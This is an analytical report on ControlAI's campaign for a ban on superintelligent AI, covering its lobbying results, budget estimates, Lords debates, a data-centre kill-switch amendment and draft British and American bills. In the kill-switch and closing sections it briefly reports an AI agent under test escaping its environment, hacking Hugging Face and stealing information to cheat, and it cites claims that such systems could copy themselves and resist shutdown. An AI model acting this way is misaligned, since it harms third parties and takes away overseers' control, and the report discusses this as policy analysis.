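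About 48.5% of legislators who did not already support the campaign when they came to a meeting went on to sign. That is a high rate for such a strange subject, although people who accept an invitation to discuss superintelligence are probably more open to persuasion than those who ignore it. The rate also cannot account for all 125 supporters, since even 160 meetings with different undecided legislators would yield only about 78. Perhaps a third of the supporters therefore signed in some other way, for instance by replying to an email.

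Recruitment has slowed. Miotti's summary of the *ControlAI 2025 impact report* (2026) gives a total of more than 110 British supporters by January 2026, or about eight a month. From then until May, the group added no more than about five a month. In August, its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave the total as "over 125". The easiest people to persuade may have signed first, and by then ControlAI was also working on bills and amendments.

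### A comparison with eight other campaigns

Other campaigns' results help show whether 125 is a lot. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns that had asked individuals for public support. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclosed this and that ControlAI had commented on their draft. Some of their figures came from ControlAI.

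They chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns with different methods and sizes. For each they recorded the number of supporters, the time it took, the staff who dealt with parliament and how much the campaign asked of people. They also noted whether it had started with advantages such as well-connected founders or famous early supporters. Two of the eight, run by Greenpeace and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, recruited voters and local councillors. The other six recruited parliamentarians, and dividing the study's totals by time and staff gives these approximate rates:

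| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | 3 | 23 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
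| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

lgonza and the co-author concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in the set. The first row supports them, but it includes members of the devolved legislatures, whereas the People's Pledge figure counts only MPs. Since about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are peers, it was recruiting some 35 MPs a year to the People's Pledge's 87. Counting Westminster alone, its results per adviser are close to those of the People's Pledge and at the low end of the range for Zero Hour. ControlAI did about as well as good campaigns do, which is still impressive given how new the subject was. Before it started, the only sitting legislator anywhere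 whom the study's authors could find on a statement about AI extinction risk was the US congressman Ted Lieu.

They also wrote that ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts and no public sentiment to draw on. Both claims look too strong. ControlAI's deepfakes campaign had won the support of 64 UK legislators earlier in 2024. The study counts public opinion as favourable to the People's Pledge because a YouGov poll found 61% support for a referendum, but in ControlAI's own 2023 YouGov poll, 74% wanted the government to prevent superhuman AI.

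The study acknowledges that it measures the recruitment of supporters, not changes in policy. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum. The study could not determine how many supporters would have come to the same view from reading the news, or separate the merits of the method from those of the people using it.

They also counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. They offer this as a measure of the opposition ControlAI faced, but acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers. Still, the campaign had barely reached ministers, who decide what the government does.

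### Canada, the United States and Germany

ControlAI's only employee in Canada had never worked in policy. According to Miotti and colleagues, this person briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and in February 2026 held more meetings with members of parliament than any other lobbyist in the country. The work led to several parliamentary hearings on AI. Miotti and his colleague Samuel Buteau testified, as did Leahy, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, and David Krueger of the campaign group Evitable. Most of the witnesses were already alarmed about extinction, so the hearings show that ControlAI could get the subject onto the agenda, but not how it would fare against opponents.

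ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence, a more direct request than the British statement. By August 2026 it counted over 30 Canadian supporters. It also had one employee in Germany, and had briefed more than 400 lawmakers across all four countries.

Progress in the United States was slower. By spring 2026, with little more than one employee, the group had briefed 18 members of Congress in person and met staff from over 90 congressional offices. Congress has 535 voting members, and aides may not pass on what they hear to the members they work for. In March, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as its US director. He moved to Washington to lead the work.

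### A 10% chance for $50 million a year

ControlAI had achieved this with fewer than 15 staff. In their April appeal, Miotti and colleagues estimated that a budget of about $50 million a year would give the group roughly a 10% chance of winning an international ban, and $500 million a year about 30%. They called the $50 million figure very rough and thought it could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million.

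With $50 million, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months, and another six or so for state legislatures. It would more than triple its work in Britain and match its current British effort in the other G7 countries and the EU. It would spend about $16 million on advertising, which would pay for between 700 million and 5.3 billion views at typical YouTube prices of $3 to $23 per thousand. ControlAI also hoped to expand its mailing list from 180,000 people to two million. About 2% of subscribers act when it asks them to contact a lawmaker, so each request to the larger list might produce 40,000 messages.

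These plans are fairly concrete, but the odds are guesses by two of the authors, who both arrived at about 10% and 30%. One first listed the obstacles and estimated the chance of overcoming each, assuming success with the earlier ones. This author then abandoned the calculation, reasoning that people can make the product of such probabilities as low as they like by adding steps, and settled on a gut feeling.

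The appeal has six obstacles in a footnote:

- ControlAI must keep a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its low-end estimates, such as views per advertising dollar, must hold.
- The approach must work at $50 million a year, and donors must keep paying if one year isn't enough.
- The issue must become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
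- Governments pushing for a ban must act on a correct understanding of the risk, without public debate becoming confused.
- The United States, China and other major powers must join, or the countries that do must be strong enough to deter the rest.

For all six to have a 10% chance of succeeding, they must average about 68% each, assuming the earlier ones succeed. For a 30% chance, they must average about 82%. If each had a 50% chance, the total would be 1.6%. The last obstacle looks much harder than a 68% chance implies. If its chance is 20%, the other five must average 87% for the total to reach 10%, and one of those five is making superintelligence a leading political issue in several countries at once.

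Taken at face value, the first $50 million of annual budget adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, at $5 million per point. The next $450 million adds twenty, at $22.5 million per point, which is four and a half times the cost. The $5 million figure assumes that ControlAI would have no chance on its existing budget. Both figures are annual, so over a three-year campaign they would rise to $15 million and $67.5 million.

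Miotti and colleagues think they can win cheaply because almost nobody wants to die, so no large group will oppose them. They say their budget is at least ten times smaller than those of American campaigns on abortion, marijuana and the employment status of gig workers, but by their own figures those campaigns cost $185 million to $400 million, which is four to eight times as much. The larger weakness in their argument is that people who do not want to die can still oppose a ban, either because they doubt that superintelligence would cause extinction or because they think a rival will build it anyway.

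### Objections and replies

The appeal's original title included the 10% figure, and some readers objected at once. One asked why the larger budget should give a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.003%, and asked for a record of accurate forecasts, even if only of ControlAI's own costs and results. Another replied that people on the forum state gut feelings as probabilities all the time. The authors said that any estimate involving public opinion would depend on guesses, but they changed the title, and the critic withdrew a downvote. The critic was right that the numbers add little to the words "long shot". A donor would learn more from ControlAI's targets for the next year and whether it met them.

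Another reader thought that at least 90% of the group's growth should be in the United States, because people on Capitol Hill mostly deride even the EU AI Act and would not follow a British or Canadian example. ControlAI answered that it planned to spend 60% of its advertising money and add the most policy staff in the United States, but that a treaty needs several countries behind it, and two or three determined middle powers could get negotiations started. That is a reasonable hedge, but ControlAI's best results still come from Britain, while its own list of obstacles makes American opinion indispensable.

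The most serious objection was that warnings could speed up the race. Fear of AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a reader argued that politicians, whose job is to gain power, would respond to news of a superweapon by trying to get it first. A co-author replied that people mostly carry on with what they already do. Altman was an entrepreneur, so he started a company, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was an AI researcher, so he researched AI. Decisions in a democracy involve many more people, which should favour caution.

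But if people keep doing what they already do, defence ministries will look for weapons. One reader pointed out that politics had done fairly well at limiting nuclear arms, and another answered that politics had also created them. A supporter of the plan thought the extra danger was small because many powerful people already know about AI. That is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's claim that they do not know about the risk.

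Donors could also fund more modest work, such as better tests for dangerous abilities, which might reduce the risk with or without a ban. Miotti and colleagues do not estimate what their $50 million would achieve there, and in effect argue that nothing short of a ban is enough. One defender of the appeal argued in the comments that everyone will die without a global ban and that no other plan for getting one exists, so it makes little sense to weigh the side effects of raising awareness. To someone that certain, even a 1% chance of success would justify the money. Someone who thinks humanity will probably survive without a ban has much more to lose if the warnings start an arms race, and more reason to fund the tests.

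## Debates, an amendment and a bill to ban superintelligence, 2026

ControlAI's briefings began to lead to parliamentary business in January 2026, when the House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in a month. Both were short debates on a question to the government, which end without a vote but require a minister to answer on the record.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had recently warned of autonomous AI that might evade human control, and Fairfax asked what the government was doing about it. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he wanted ministers to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech.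 Several other peers quoted the same warnings from AI company heads, and Baroness Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because the House had already heard them.

Lord Leong answered for the government that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by the bodies that already oversee fields such as finance or data protection. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and that he personally thought a single AI bill covering everything would be very difficult. Clement-Jones's question identified a gap in this approach, because a system that escapes from a laboratory would do its damage before any regulator of its use could act.

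On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. "I record my thanks to ControlAI for the support it is giving me," he said, according to Hansard. He pointed out that countries had agreed to a nuclear treaty during the Cold War and later to a ban on chemical weapons. He also noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just said he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined.

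This time several peers disagreed. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, since the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump. Lord Tarassenko, after consulting colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred an ethics commission, and asked the government to consult on a legal duty for companies to open their models to the institute, which now tests them by voluntary agreement. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West restrained itself. He said superintelligence was easier to hide than a nuclear programme and that the first to get it would probably take everything.

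Markham's example of al-Qaeda is weak as long as training the best models takes enormous data centres, though better algorithms may change that. He was also arguing against a unilateral moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. His objection applies better to the bill that followed in September, which would bind Britain before any other country.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, offered no moratorium. She repeated that existing regulators were best placed to act, said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and declined to speculate about legislation. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer for the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, Lloyd had already accepted that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", and the government went no further in the two debates.

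### A kill switch for data centres

In March, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting important computer systems. The amendment, New Clause 12, would give a minister a last-resort power to order data centres in Britain to shut down in an AI security or operational emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. ControlAI worked on the amendment with Sobel, and Miotti had wanted such a power since 2023.

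The clause defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI hoped this would be the first definition of superintelligence in any law. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* in July, Sobel asked the House of Lords to take up the clause in the autumn, so the Commons had evidently not adopted it.

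By then Sobel had a new argument, based on an incident in which an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal information that would help it cheat. A British kill switch would have done little about this unless the agent was running on machines in Britain. Sobel acknowledged that the kill switch had limits and said the deeper problem was what to do about systems more capable than the people guarding them. He announced a bill for September that would prohibit building such systems.

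### A definition based on power

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* states that the group wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. He told the Commons that a superintelligent system would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

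An MP using this procedure needs only a title at first and can publish the full text later. The bill's title and reported definition each differ by one word from ControlAI's May draft, without changing the meaning. Parliament lists the measure as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, omitting "Security", and *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report on the bill's introduction by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes a definition with "capability" instead of "capabilities".

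The May draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention human intelligence, so it avoids the problem that intelligence has no unit of measurement. It also excludes harmless specialist systems, which matters because Tarassenko had told the Lords that AlphaFold already counts as superhuman in its narrow field.

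However, the definition might cover a program that could do nothing except break into government networks, even though it would not be more capable than humans across essentially all tasks. The definition also depends on what a system *can* do, so a court might have to decide whether a model could defeat the police without anyone having seen it do so.

Partly for this reason the bill also covers precursors, of which it recognises three kinds.

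| Precursor | What the draft names | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what, and report suspected offences |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against improving them, such as filtering training data |
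| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may intentionally engage in it |

The Home Secretary could add to each list. The draft has no compute limit and no licences, although both were central to *A Narrow Path*. A company could train a model of any size in Britain if it took the prescribed precautions and committed none of the offences. The government would not have to keep lowering a compute limit, but inspectors would be without the rule that is easiest to check.

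### Intent, recklessness and life imprisonment

Under the draft, a person would commit an offence by intentionally working to develop superintelligence or to make its development easier. The second part is broad, because it includes any activity meant to materially improve one of the listed skills. For example, a security company would be deliberately improving a listed skill if it trained a model to break into networks on its own, even if the aim was to help clients find their weaknesses before attackers did. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

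The other main offence is recklessness. The prosecution would have to show a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence, and that the accused ignored the risk or carried on where a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a listed skill. New general-purpose models are often better at hacking than earlier ones, so their developers would often face this presumption. Their defence would then depend on a jury's view of what a reasonable AI developer does, and on whether they had followed the Home Secretary's precautions.

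Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Leong had cited the same two figures in January as the maximum fine that Ofcom, the communications regulator, can impose on companies. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined £2 billion, plus up to about £2.7 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware, and normally destroy them.

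Inspectors could enter business premises, demand records and test a model without letting its developer watch. If a model's abilities were nearing a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule. The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer leniency to companies that report their own accidents. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban and, every six months, hold an international meeting of ministers and rehearse their emergency plans.

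### Would AI-led research be a crime?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Suppose a company in London were in the same position. (The bill would not cover work that Anthropic does wholly in California, since a substantial part of the activity has to take place in the United Kingdom.)

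The draft defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent". The activities covered include designing, training and testing models. The draft gives no percentage for "substantial", but a quarter of a company's research sounds like enough. Because the definition concerns an objective, a company aiming for a quarter might fall under the definition before reaching it.

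The remaining element is autonomy, for which the prosecution would need to prove two conditions. First, the AI must determine or materially influence the aims, designs or methods of the research. A model that leads a project does this almost by definition. Second, no human may have specified or approved those aims, designs and methods "in advance of each material stage". Whether the research counts as autonomous therefore depends on what supervision involves at this company.

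If a model proposes an experiment and a researcher approves both the design and, before it starts, the training run, the model lacks material autonomy. The company then commits no offence under this clause, whether its models lead 26% of the research or 90%. In another case, a researcher asks on Monday for a better training method, the model chooses and runs forty experiments, each based on the last, and the researcher reads the results on Friday. The researcher approved the aim in advance but not the methods. This would probably be an offence unless a court treated the whole week as a single stage. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, the same as for building superintelligence.

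A researcher might approve two hundred plans a day without reading them. For the listed skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on research has no such wording and depends only on whether a person approved. A defence lawyer would certainly point out the difference. As models get faster and the danger grows, companies will be tempted to approve more and read less, which will make the clause weaker.

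So neither Anthropic's phrase "under human supervision" nor the 26% settles the matter. The company could pass this test and still face a charge of recklessness if the research produced a model that was much better at hacking. Even so, the bill is milder than *A Narrow Path*, which would have forbidden using one language model to help considerably with the next, no matter who approved it. Under the bill, inspectors could also look for a record of who approved what and when.

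The bill has drafting errors. The definition of material autonomy refers to its own subsection when it clearly means the previous one, and the penalty for failing to take precautions cites a subsection that creates no offence. A committee could fix these errors quickly, but they would have to be fixed in a law that can send people to prison for life.

### The government says no

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. The letter from MPs and peers to Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, followed three days later. Its signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan. They wanted Burnham to support the bill and to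 pursue an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

Burnham took up part of the second request. He promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a global code, though not a ban. At the Labour conference his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there.

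John Buyers of the law firm CMS said in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer that trains on copyrighted work without permission risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to commit a crime, and it may train freely on material it owns or has licensed. The government is also trying to end the shortage of data centres, which would remove any protection the shortage gives Britain. Lloyd had boasted to the Lords in January of five "AI growth zones" that would speed up construction.

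Private members' bills rarely become law without government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness. The second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was set for Friday 13 November. Private members' bills compete for a few hours of debate on such Fridays, and a single MP can block any that the House has not reached by the end. The bill had not become law by early December. Sobel had said in July that it might not deliver an international agreement by itself but would force the government to reckon with the threat. It did fairly well at that more modest aim, since it drew an explanation, though a poor one, from the minister.

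In September, Parliament's joint committee on human rights also pressed the government to pass a different kind of law, a comprehensive AI bill with a new system of oversight (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). The government could pass such a bill if it wanted to be seen acting on AI, and leave superintelligence out.

### Supporters and their reasons

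Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, made the security case for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. The defence think tank RUSI published it as a guest commentary and does not adopt its views as its own. Browne recalled that before the first nuclear test some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead, but nobody has done a reassuring calculation for superintelligence. Browne also argued that, unlike a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument, a superintelligent system could copy itself and resist being shut down, so no state has an interest in anyone building it.

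The missing calculation is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. Browne's other argument directly answers Markham's. If nobody can control superintelligence, nobody can win the race to build it, and every government should want a ban. But if the first country to build it could control it, Markham would be right to worry about which country that is. Most of the disagreement about a British ban is over whether superintelligence can be controlled, which the bill's wording can't settle.

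Some of ControlAI's allies have goals besides a ban. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), a sympathetic article, described Baroness Berger as leading the effort through ControlAI. For her, success meant "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI, together with guardrails and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. A country can invest in AI and still prohibit its most dangerous form, but greater investment gives it more to lose from the prohibition.

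### The American bill

On 3 September, five days before Sobel's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, which they introduced on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand such a ban. The sponsors' summary does not mention ControlAI. The group has said it is working with legislators in other countries, but that is not evidence that it contributed to this bill.

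The American bill is harsher than the British one in that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. *A Narrow Path* would have required a licence from the same threshold. The American bill's maximum prison sentence is milder, at 20 years instead of life, though companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

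TIME published an article by Miotti on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

The American bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition, which resembles the British approach, is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

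The criticism of the wording is fair, because a chatbot that matches an ordinary person at law, medicine and programming arguably covers a broad range already. The British definition is less open to it, because nobody has shown that any AI on sale could defeat the army or the police. But the first skill on the British list is breaking into computer networks without human direction, and OpenAI's agent had done that in July.
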